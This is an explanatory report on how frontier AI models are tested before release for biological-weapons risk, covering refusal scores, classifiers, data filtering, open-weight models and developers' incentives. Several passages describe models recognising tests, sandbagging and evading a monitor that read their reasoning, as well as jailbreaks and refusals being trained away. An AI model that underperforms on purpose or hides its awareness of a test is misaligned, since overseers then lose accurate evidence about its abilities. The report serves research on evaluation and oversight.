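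These measures could make a product safer than its refusal score suggests. Suppose an attacker needs six weeks of help, and monitoring leads the developer to close the account after two days. A test of individual prompts would count every answer the attacker received as a failure, even though the developer had cut off most of the help. But an attacker using a vetted customer's stolen account might bypass the classifiers, and a good score for the public version would not reveal that risk.

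Testing these layers would require different measurements. Evaluators could send simulated attackers through the service and record how many the monitoring detects, how long detection takes and how many honest users it flags. They could also submit false applications for trusted access to see how many the developer approves. Both tests would need the developer's cooperation and realistic ordinary traffic, because the number of false alarms depends on how many honest users there are.

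Until someone runs such tests, an important part of the safety case depends on the developer's judgement. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. It assumed that it would notice new jailbreaks quickly and could often fix them within 1 to 10 days. In a test, it had retrained a classifier in less than an hour, but it reported no measurement of how long it would take to discover a jailbreak that an attacker was using in secret.

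## What can a pre-release result not show?

Developers test a model to predict what people could do with it after release and whether the safeguards would stop them. The tests address narrower questions, so their results support only some conclusions.

| Result | What it supports | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| High score on a written test or computer task | The model can do tasks of that kind, unless the test gave away its answers | A person could carry out an attack with the model's help |
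| Low score | The model failed under the conditions of the test | The model lacks the ability |
| Low score from a safeguards-off variant, after skilled testers tried hard to improve it | The model probably lacks the ability | New tools or better prompts will not change this |
| Refusal | The model declined that request, worded in that way | The model does not know the answer, or the user got nothing useful |
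| Testers get past the safeguards | The safeguards can fail | Ordinary attackers will get past them easily |
| Testers fail to get past the safeguards | The safeguards held against those people for that long | No way past them exists |
| Any result from before release | The tested version behaved this way in that set-up | Later versions and other products will behave the same way |

Getting a dangerous answer from a model is usually stronger evidence than failing to get one, because even one such answer shows that the model can produce it. If a tester never gets one, the model may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused, or the tester may have asked the wrong questions.

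### What scores and refusals leave open

A high score does not establish that an attack would work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a variant of Astra with safeguards off produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on its DNA screening task. SecureBio's experts had concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it may not work in practice.

Anthropic has similar doubts about a related SecureBio test, on which Claude Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for one of ten pathogens. The automatic marking can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not work. A low score on this test is therefore not reassuring either, and Anthropic plans to stop reporting it.

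Experts can judge feasibility better than a marking program, but their ratings depend on who is using the model. Anthropic's specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rated them as largely feasible. A group of the company's science fellows attempted a similar exercise, but their plans had significant gaps and received only a "marginally feasible" rating. Reviewers found that some of the model's figures were guesses, and that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of its errors. The specialists also disagreed. Two chemists compared the model's help to that of a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it zero out of four. All these ratings were of plans on paper, and the Active Site trial showed how much can go wrong between advice and a laboratory result.

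Low scores depend on refusals and on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Astra's raw score on OpenAI's test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting was 63.3%, well below the 80% indicative threshold, but counting refusals as correct raises it to 90.0%, so the model's real ability could be on either side of the threshold.

A low score is more convincing if it stays low when testers remove the refusals. On a test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function, Astra scored 0.40 and a safeguards-off variant scored 0.35, where 1 would be perfect, so refusals do not explain the low score. OpenAI set its threshold at 0.60 after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged that choosing one was difficult. It described the task as more constrained than open-ended design. The score is good evidence that Astra is weak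 at this kind of prediction, but weaker evidence that it could not help an expert develop a new threat.

Faults in a test can make even a very low score hard to interpret. OpenAI has retired a test in which models had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The test did not state that only one was correct, but some checkpoints inferred this from a label left in its software. Choosing one protein at random would give a score of about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra 0%, so the scores may reflect how the models handled the format more than their knowledge of proteins.

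A model may also refuse a task but still give part of the answer, as GPT-5.5 did in some agent tasks. SecureBio found that the model partly or completely refused the DNA screening task in 23% of runs, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Counting these runs as successful refusals would overestimate the protection that refusals provide.

### One version at one time

Outside testers usually have days or weeks with a model, while an attacker may have months. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could evade monitoring, but OpenAI reports that limited time made the analysis less thorough and that the institute could not finish testing the model as an agent.

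The results in a system card may also come from several versions of a model. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier safeguards-off snapshot because refusals had lowered the results of other versions. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Anthropic believed this did not significantly affect its conclusions, but it described the extent of the problem only as "a small fraction" of tasks. The system card's summary of findings attributes the evaluations to the final snapshot, and only the detailed account shows that some scores came from an earlier one.

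After release, one model can power several products. A capability test of the model behind Claude Fable 5.1 overstates what the public would normally get, because the weaker Claude Opus 5 can take over when a classifier blocks a biology request. OpenAI published its system card for Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that use Astra. Tests of a model answering separate questions would be weak evidence about an agent that can keep working on a task, unless the developer also tested that set-up.

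#### Changes after release

Safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. In SecureBio's repeated BioTIER runs between 6 October and early November 2026, most models' scores stayed steady, but two changed markedly. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of benign prompts in one run and 56.7% a week later. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the high-risk prompts in early October and about 80% a month later, so it let through about 34 more of them.

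SecureBio traced both changes to blocks imposed by the developer's system, not to refusals by the model itself. This fits Anthropic's statement in November that it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives. In an earlier comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on high-risk prompts rose from 46% to 74%. Almost all of the later refusals were system-level blocks, which suggests Google had added or tightened a classifier.

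A refusal score from launch can become too high or too low within weeks if the developer changes a classifier. Capability results should last longer, because changing a classifier does not change what the model knows. They can still become outdated if users find better prompts, or if the developer adds tools or updates the model.

### Models that recognise a test

Some models can detect when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly (sandbagging) and appear less capable than it is. It might also refuse more often than it would with a real user, and appear safer than it is.

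Testers cannot rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*).

Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.1 recognised tests without saying so, using a tool that turns a model's internal activity into written descriptions. In some conversations, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the exchange as a test, although it never said so and behaved well. In others, it appeared to recognise a test of whether it would refuse, regard the situation as fake, and comply anyway. Awareness of a test can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe, so testers can't correct for it by assuming that every refusal score is too high. These findings do not show how common the behaviour is, because Anthropic chose conversations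 that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early snapshot of the model.

Anthropic also looked for sandbagging in 500 randomly chosen transcripts of automated biology tests taken by a version of the model with its safeguards off. Another model rated each transcript for signs of sandbagging and scored none above 1 out of 10. If that grader could recognise every case, finding none in 500 would suggest that sandbagging occurs in fewer than about 0.6% of transcripts.

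OpenAI's experiments with Astra suggest that a grader might miss some cases of deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told the model to underperform on WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then told it to avoid detection as well. Of the questions Astra got wrong under these instructions, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably".

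If Anthropic's grader were no better than OpenAI's monitor, it could have found no cases in 500 transcripts even if the model had sandbagged in about 5% of them. This is only an illustration, because the companies used different models and graders, and OpenAI had told its model to hide what it was doing. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but didn't tell it to avoid detection, the monitor caught about as many cases as before. Neither experiment found a model underperforming in biology of its own accord.

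The possibility still matters for decisions about thresholds. If Astra's adjusted score on OpenAI's troubleshooting test had fallen by the same 16 points, it would have dropped from 90% to 74%, below the 80% threshold. Sandbagging mainly weakens the case that a model is below a threshold such as Critical or CB-2. It casts less doubt on high scores, because a model can hide knowledge more easily than fake it. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 partly because experts saw weak ideas and poor strategic judgement in their sessions, which were not among the 500 transcripts.

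### Can outsiders check the conclusions?

Readers can check a developer's reasoning only if they know how it ran the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with the STREAM reporting standard. Together, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria in the comparison, and fully met eight. These totals combine the best parts of all three, so each report alone disclosed less. Claude 4's report, for example, met at most 11 criteria for any single test.

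None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Three of these omissions make it particularly hard to judge a developer's conclusions:

- Example questions: without one, readers cannot tell whether a private test requires the model to recall facts or to plan.
- Full details of elicitation: without these, a low score could mean that the testers made little effort.
- Results that would have changed the conclusion: without these, a developer can fit its explanation to whatever it finds.

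A small change in a test's format can hide progress from one model to the next. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, but it had used an easier version in which each question has a single correct answer. On the version SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Anthropic handled a similar problem more openly in 2026. After it updated its version of the same test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic published both sets of scores and said the differences were not meaningful for CB-1.

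The comparison covers only three reports from a few months of 2025. The three researchers who made it had all helped to write STREAM, but they invited each company to dispute their assessments. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the 2026 system cards for Astra and Mythos 5.1 support this. Both give a benchmark of concern for many of their biology tests, so readers can see which scores the developer would have found notable.

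#### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can describe its tests fully and still report only half of what readers need. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should test each model both without safeguards and with them. Their reasoning covers four combinations of results:

| | Model with safeguards refuses reliably | Model with safeguards often complies |
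|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous capability found without safeguards** | Probably safe to offer as a service or to release openly | May be safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous capability found without safeguards** | May be safe as a restricted service, but not as an open-weight model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

If a company reports only that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests, readers can't tell whether the model would be harmless or highly dangerous without those refusals. The difference becomes important if someone steals the model's parameters or gets past its safeguards. Reporting only a dangerous capability leaves readers unsure what the public can obtain. The table is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that weak elicitation could put a model in the wrong row.

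A review of company practice found that OpenAI had reported results for o1 both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested only a "low-refusal" version, without saying how often it refused, and Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. Outside evaluators also worked mostly with safeguarded versions. Their access has since improved in some cases. For Astra, SecureBio had a checkpoint with safeguards off and two safeguarded configurations.

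Published results do not always apply to the finished product. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests in Astra's system card without the production classifiers, and noted that the tests measured only one layer of protection.

#### What has to stay secret

Developers have a good reason to withhold some of this information. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information that could itself help someone cause harm from publicity that draws attention to a danger. Publishing exactly how testers got the best performance out of a model could create both problems, since an attacker might copy their methods.

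The Forum's three reporting tiers, for the public, for trusted experts and for those responsible for fixing a weakness, are a compromise. Its experts disagreed about where details of elicitation belong. Many wanted them to be public, but the Forum placed them in the trusted tier and suggested that developers publish less sensitive information, such as the hours spent or the general type of tool used. Readers could then distinguish a brief attempt from a serious one without learning the method.

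Some experts the Forum consulted also wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model *lacks* a dangerous ability. This is sensible because such claims depend most on good elicitation, and publishing the details would reveal less to an attacker. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may have reason to publish little more than the overall level of risk.

But secrecy does not explain every omission. In March 2025 the Forum recommended that reports on benchmarks include one example question, with any hazardous details removed. The three reports compared with STREAM all came out later, and none included one. Google also left out the human experts' scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the other two companies had published.

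When details are too sensitive to publish, a developer can show them to an independent organisation that then confirms publicly whether the testing followed good practice. STREAM accepts this in place of full disclosure. Bowen and colleagues want the law to require companies to give approved government bodies their results with and without safeguards. Either arrangement would let someone outside the company check its conclusions, but the public would have to trust the checker, and the check would cover only the model versions the checker had seen.

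## Where can harmful behaviour be removed, in training or in deployment?

When tests show that a model gives dangerous help, the developer can remove the model's ability to give it, remove its willingness, or block the answer before it reaches the user. The user may see the same refusal in each case, but an attacker who gets past it can obtain the help only if the model is still able to give it.

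In the example of the library assistant, trained refusals and a classifier both leave the murderer's name in the model, so a reader who gets past them learns it. If the librarians had trained the model without the novel, it could not reveal the name unless a review naming the murderer was left in its training data or the reader pasted in the last chapter.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) divides developers' measures similarly, and also includes controls on who can use the model. Developers change what a model can do and which requests it refuses mainly in training, while classifiers, account monitoring and access rules operate outside the finished model.

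### Removing the ability

The most direct method is to filter the training data. Before training begins, the developer uses programs to find and remove hazardous documents. The main drawback is that this also removes knowledge that medicine needs. Filters miss some hazardous documents, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may gain a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless.

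A developer can instead try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning. This avoids training a new model from scratch, but people can sometimes recover the knowledge with modest effort. Another proposal is to teach the model plausible falsehoods about dangerous procedures, but these could also mislead honest researchers.

#### Evidence from language models

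*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effects of filtering training data last. The researchers trained several language models of the same design from scratch on different data. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, while a milder one used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

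The filtered models did poorly on WMDP, the public test of hazardous knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then trained the models further on text related to biological threats, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within a few hundred.

But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. A second safeguard, added after training, helped, but no defence in the study stopped an attacker who combined methods.

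The models were also small. O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered one only until it answered half of the four-option WMDP questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. A frontier model knows far more science and reasons better, so it might work out more of what a filter had removed. The study is good evidence that filtering makes knowledge hard to restore in a small model, but it can't show how well the same filter would work in a frontier model.

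#### Evidence from biological models

Filtering has worked less well in a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genetic model, left a large class of viruses, including those that infect humans, out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduces BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether the missing knowledge could be recovered.

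In some cases, the capability returned after less than an hour of retraining on a single chip. In others, it returned only partly, or showed no significant recovery after much longer training. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, Evo 2's average correlation with laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect. That was close to the score of a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers also found useful signals inside Evo 2 before retraining it, so the filter had not removed everything it was meant to.

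These results cover one model, and the recovered ability was weak. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, said that a correlation of about 0.2 was far too low for reliable misuse.

The two studies tested different kinds of model and measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. The results may differ because a written fact can appear in only a few documents, whereas patterns in genetic sequences recur across many organisms, including those the filter leaves in the training data. If so, filtering would work better against specific written knowledge than against a general skill at reading genomes.

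#### What developers do with their own models

In mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, its members' safety frameworks all mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers, but only some mentioned data filtering.

When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it reported that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved the amount of data it used from several biology collections (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

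OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about the same on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have scored worse. But halving a collection is much milder than removing it, so this result is weak evidence about stricter filters. Wallace and colleagues also concluded, more hopefully, that an attacker might gain little from putting the biology data back.

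OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model whose extra life-science training did not specifically cover virology or the creation of biological threats. The model beat or matched GPT-5.5 on every biological risk test except the one on virology troubleshooting. OpenAI does not say in the card whether it also filtered the training data, so readers can't tell how much of the model's weakness in virology was deliberate.

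### Changing what the model is willing to do

In refusal training, the developer shows a model examples of harmful requests with suitable refusals, then rewards it for responding similarly. People can judge the responses, or another model can judge them against written principles. The developer may also train on prompts that earlier versions failed to refuse.

The examples can include safe answers as well as refusals. If asked who the murderer is, the library assistant might decline to name anyone but discuss how detective novelists plant clues. In biology, a model might explain how laboratories work safely without giving the practical detail an attacker needs. Honest users get a useful answer, but the developer has to decide how much detail is safe.

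This training costs much less than building a new model, and it works wherever the model runs, including for customers who are exempt from the classifiers. However, the model also refuses to help some legitimate researchers. If the training fails to stop an attacker, they get the model's full ability because it still has all its knowledge.

OpenAI gave gpt-oss further training that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while its scores on general tests held up.

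### Controlling the output and the user

Classifiers don't change what the model knows or which requests it will answer, so if one misses a harmful request, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own refusal. A developer can set classifiers differently for different customers, but they block some honest users and can delay answers.

Developers can monitor accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal, and then investigate, restrict or close an account. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported accounts, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards.

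Monitoring works partly after the fact, so a banned user may keep any help they got before the ban. It also intrudes on users' privacy, and a virologist's ordinary work can look suspicious. If monitoring fails, a patient attacker can keep collecting answers as long as the other safeguards allow it.

#### Trusted access and GPT-Rosalind

Trusted access shifts much of the protection from restricting answers to vetting users. OpenAI's main example is GPT-Rosalind, a series of life-science models launched in April 2026. In September, OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, and its *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* announced sponsored access for academic laboratories in October.

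Applicants must show a legitimate scientific purpose, a credible use for the model and the ability to control who uses it. OpenAI also checks the identity of businesses and has a separate route for government work such as biodefence. Approved customers must restrict the model to staff who need it and guard against misuse by insiders.

In return, these users get a model with far fewer restrictions. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The company called trusted access its primary safeguard and used no automated monitors to block answers in real time. The model was still meant to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a weapon, and OpenAI could investigate customers or withdraw their access.

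An intruder with a stolen account, or a dishonest employee, would therefore face fewer obstacles than a member of the public. The remaining protections would be the model's refusal of plainly malicious requests, the customer's own controls and OpenAI's monitoring. The approach also excludes honest researchers whose organisations can't meet the conditions.

OpenAI built the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, without any new training, according to Infobae. It has the same parameters as GPT-6 Astra but refuses much less often, so the difference must come from something outside the parameters, such as the instructions OpenAI gives the model. OpenAI can therefore turn off some of Astra's refusals without retraining it. GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses more than GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which refused only 1.8% of the questions on OpenAI's test of biological risk knowledge.

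The option to relax refusals for approved users gives developers a reason to keep virology knowledge in a model. A company that filters this knowledge out of its main model can't later offer it to vaccine researchers by changing a setting. It would have to train a second model, or give approved users the missing documents and rely on the model being able to interpret them.

### Why open-weight models are the hard case

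Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own hardware, so the developer can't screen requests, monitor users or close accounts. It also can't withdraw the model, because copies may be anywhere. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that this makes every decision before release more important.

Trained refusals remain when someone downloads the model, but users can train them away. Steph Guerra told RAND in an interview that she and her colleagues there had tested several open-weight models. They found the models' capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and removing the safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra gave no prices or test scores, so the interview supports a general conclusion better than a comparison between particular models.

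She also said that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack. This is why RAND (2026) recommends nine measures that go well beyond the model, including wider screening of orders for biological materials and faster responses to outbreaks. It warns that several would lose their effect if the United States acted alone.

Open-weight models also limit what a closed model's safeguards can achieve, because attackers can switch to them. Zhang cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so strict safeguards on a closed model may keep a new ability out of reach for only about that long.

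There is a serious case for open models. In a July letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help defenders find and fix weaknesses. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models when investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack. That example comes from cybersecurity, though, where a defender can often repair a flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

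#### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer that plans to release a model's weights can test what an attacker could modify it to do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues criticised the usual practice of reporting how often an open model refuses harmful requests, because it covers only the version the developer released.

They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser. They compared it with other open models and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had judged o3 below its High threshold.

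The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that also had a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, but would not advance the frontier much. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

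The comparison was stricter for gpt-oss than for its rivals, because OpenAI did not give the other open models the same dangerous training. Its weakness is that it uses existing open models as the standard, and that baseline rises with every release, which can hide a large total increase. The comparison with o3 partly guards against this, because that baseline stays the same when a rival releases a new model.

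Few developers appear to test open-weight models in ways suited to such models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four criteria they checked, and most met none.

### Which tests reward a deeper fix?

A tester's choice of method determines which kinds of fix can improve the result.

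| Test | What is enough for a good result |
|---|---|
| Harmful prompts sent to the finished product | A classifier, trained refusals or a missing ability |
| The same prompts with the classifiers off | Trained refusals or a missing ability |
| Knowledge questions for a safeguards-off variant | A missing ability |
| Knowledge questions after testers have retrained the model | A missing ability that is hard to restore |
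| Tasks for a safeguards-off variant that can search for information | An inability to do the task even with the information at hand |
| A simulated attacker who uses an account for weeks | Any of these safeguards, or monitoring that closes the account in time |

A developer could pass the first test by adding a classifier and leaving the model unchanged. That may be a reasonable fix for a product that runs only on the developer's computers, especially if the problem is urgent. But the classifier wouldn't block harmful answers to customers who are exempt from it, or to someone who stole the model. Testing with the classifiers off reveals how the model itself behaves, and SecureBio found the faulty refusals in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra this way.

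How the test is scored also matters. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 hazardous questions correctly and refuses none. The developer could train it to refuse 50 questions, including 30 it would have answered correctly, or filter its training data so that it can answer only 30 correctly and still refuses none. Both versions would give 30 correct answers, so a score that counts only correct answers would not distinguish them.

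| Version of the model | Correct | Refused | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Trained to refuse | 30 | 50 | 30% | 80% |
| Filtered | 30 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

Refusal training and removing dangerous knowledge look equally effective when a test counts refusals as wrong answers. OpenAI's adjusted scores count refusals as correct, so only a loss of ability can lower them. That makes them better for judging whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge, although they would be a poor measure of how safe the public product is.

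The timing of a test also limits which fixes are practical. Developers have to filter data before training the model, often long before outside testers see a checkpoint. SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its report. That may be long enough for a developer to adjust refusals or retrain a classifier, but changes to the training data would normally have to wait for the next model.

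## Why would testing before release make a developer remove harmful behaviour, and when would it not?

Removing a harmful behaviour costs a developer money, because staff have to do the work, the release may slip, and the product may refuse legitimate requests more often. People who expect pre-release testing to make models safer argue that it gives developers reasons to accept these costs. Critics reply that a developer can often satisfy or avoid the testers more cheaply than it can fix the model.

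### The argument for testing

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early version of the argument. The 21 researchers included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They wanted developers to use test results when deciding whether to train a model, how to release it, what to tell outsiders and how to protect it from theft. Their list of abilities to test for included giving workable instructions for a biological weapon.

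Testing can reveal faults that a developer doesn't know about and so can't fix. Models acquire abilities in training that nobody planned, and even experts can take a long time to notice them. GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could make it perform much better. A virologist testing a model may likewise spot a dangerous answer that looks like ordinary biology to the developer's staff. This reason for fixing faults doesn't depend on threats or penalties, so it applies even to a developer that already wants a safe model.

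Faults are also usually easier to fix before release. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing smaller or earlier models before a large training run, then testing again at intervals during the run. If a result is worrying, the developer can study the cause, change the data or the training method, or train a weaker model instead. After release, customers may have built products around the model, and someone may already have exploited the fault. Shevlane and colleagues also advise developers not to promise customers or investors a firm release date, because a promise makes it harder to stop.

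Publishing test results puts the developer's reputation at stake. Customers can choose a rival, journalists can ask why the company released the model, and its own employees can object. Shevlane and colleagues suggest that before release, developers share their risk assessments and their reasons for thinking the model safe, so that outsiders can criticise them. A benchmark such as BioTIER also compares many developers' models on the same prompts, which gives a company that expects to come near the bottom a reason to improve its safeguards first.

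A bad result can also delay a release or strengthen a legal claim. If a model contributed to an attack, a report showing that the developer had known about the fault would probably help the victims in court. SecureBio points out that developers already face legal risk if their models contribute to harm. It proposes that the federal government offer liability protection, called a safe harbour, to developers that submit their models for testing and deal with the risks found. This would reward a developer for fixing a fault as well as for looking for one. SecureBio also wants independent biological tests of every model the government buys or deploys, so a poor result could lose the developer sales. SecureBio would probably get more work from such a rule, so it has an interest in arguing for it.

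Developers have begun to ask for compulsory testing. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on behalf of OpenAI that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments". He called for federal law to set common requirements for testing and independent assessment, and acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the state bills it now supported. This change of position is weak evidence that testing changes behaviour, because a company that already tests its models extensively loses little from a rule that makes its rivals do the same.

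Shevlane and colleagues called testing necessary but not sufficient, and asked policymakers to require outside audits and to build evaluations into AI regulation. Their argument is therefore strongest for testing combined with something that makes the results matter to the developer.

### Putting numbers on the decision

A small calculation can show when this combination works. A developer that considers only its own interests will fix a fault before release if:

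*p* × *L* > *C* + *D*

- *p* is the chance that leaving the fault in will have consequences for the developer.
- *L* is what those consequences would cost it in lost customers, legal claims and fines.
- *C* is the cost of the fix, including the business it loses when stricter safeguards block honest users.
- *D* is the cost of delaying the release.

Suppose testers find that a new model answers a group of dangerous biology questions it should refuse. If the fault caused a scandal, the developer would lose $40 million. Fixing it would cost $8 million: $1 million to retrain a classifier to catch the questions, $2 million in business lost to extra false positives, and $5 million from a two-week delay. All these figures are invented.

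The developer thinks a scandal is 50% likely if the testers publish the result and 10% likely if they keep it private. In the private case, someone else would have to discover the fault.

| Situation | Chance of a scandal | Expected loss | Cost of fix and delay | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers publish | 50% | $20 million | $8 million | Fix |
| Result stays private | 10% | $4 million | $8 million | Release with the fault |
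| Testers publish, but the fix blocks many biologists | 50% | $20 million | $24 million | Release with the fault |
| Result stays private, but testers find the fault early enough to avoid a delay | 10% | $4 million | $3 million | Fix |

If a fix costs $8 million, the developer breaks even when the chance of a scandal is 20% (8 ÷ 40). Publication raises the chance well above that point. But if false positives cost $18 million in lost business instead of $2 million, the break-even point rises to 60%, and publication is no longer enough to justify the fix. A more precise classifier could make the fix worthwhile again. If it reduced the lost business to $6 million, the fix would cost $12 million in total, less than the expected loss of $20 million. Research that reduces false positives can therefore make developers more willing to strengthen their safeguards.

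The last row shows that early testing can lead a developer to remove harmful behaviour even without publicity. The developer has the same weak reason to act as in the second row, but the fix is cheap enough to be worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose the fault also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to an outbreak that cost society $100 billion. The expected harm would be $100 million, far more than the cost of any fix in the table, but the developer would bear only a small part of it. Lawsuits would not make up the whole difference, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Developers therefore have the least incentive to fix faults that could cause the rare, very large harms biological testing is meant to prevent.

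Real developers also have other reasons to act. Some of their staff care about preventing harm for its own sake, and their published policies call for safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, whatever those safeguards cost. Nobody can measure *p* precisely, and a company that has never had a biological incident may estimate it too low and won't find out until something goes wrong.

### How the incentive can fail

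#### Developers may avoid bad news

If a bad result is expensive, a developer may prefer a test that is unlikely to produce one. Suppose, in the private case above, that a court would award twice as much against a developer that had known about the fault. A developer that finds the fault must then either fix it for $8 million or leave it and face an expected loss of $8 million (10% of $80 million). If it never tests for the fault, its expected loss stays at $4 million, so the added liability makes not testing the cheapest choice.

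Developers can avoid bad results without cancelling a test. They might give testers only a few days, provide a version of the model that refuses many questions, or leave out the topics that worry them most. SecureBio notes that access varies between developers and that companies often define the scope of testing themselves. A weak test may even do harm, because a good result can give people false confidence, which Shevlane and colleagues list among the limitations of evaluation.

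Under the "cannot rule out" rule, a developer should gain nothing from a weak test, because such a test can't show that a model is below a threshold. The rule works only if someone other than the developer can judge the quality of the evidence. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest that industry standards or regulation could set a minimum time for pre-release testing, including the time outside testers get.

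SecureBio's safe harbour would reduce the legal penalty for knowing about a fault. But if any test earned protection, a developer might choose an easy one and become immune from claims about everything the test missed. SecureBio partly avoids this problem by requiring the developer to act on the risks found, but someone would still have to decide which tests qualify.

#### Developers may fix only what the test covers

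A developer can also improve a model's score without making the model much safer. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less when they detected an official test. An AI developer might train a model to refuse a benchmark's questions without training it to refuse similar questions that are worded differently. This can happen by accident if the benchmark's questions are online and end up in the training data.

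A developer might be tempted to choose a patch over a deeper fix. Suppose the testers publish, so doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 million. A patch aimed at the known questions costs $2 million and reduces the chance of a scandal to 15%, for a total expected cost of $8 million. A deeper fix costs $12 million and reduces the chance to 5%, for a total of $14 million. The patch is cheaper for the developer, but it leaves more of the danger in place.

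If the testers use questions the developer has never seen, the patch might reduce the chance of a scandal only to 40%. Its total expected cost would then be $18 million, so the deeper fix would be the better choice. Shevlane and colleagues recommend keeping some evaluations private for this reason, as SecureBio does, although privacy also makes the deeper fix harder to find.

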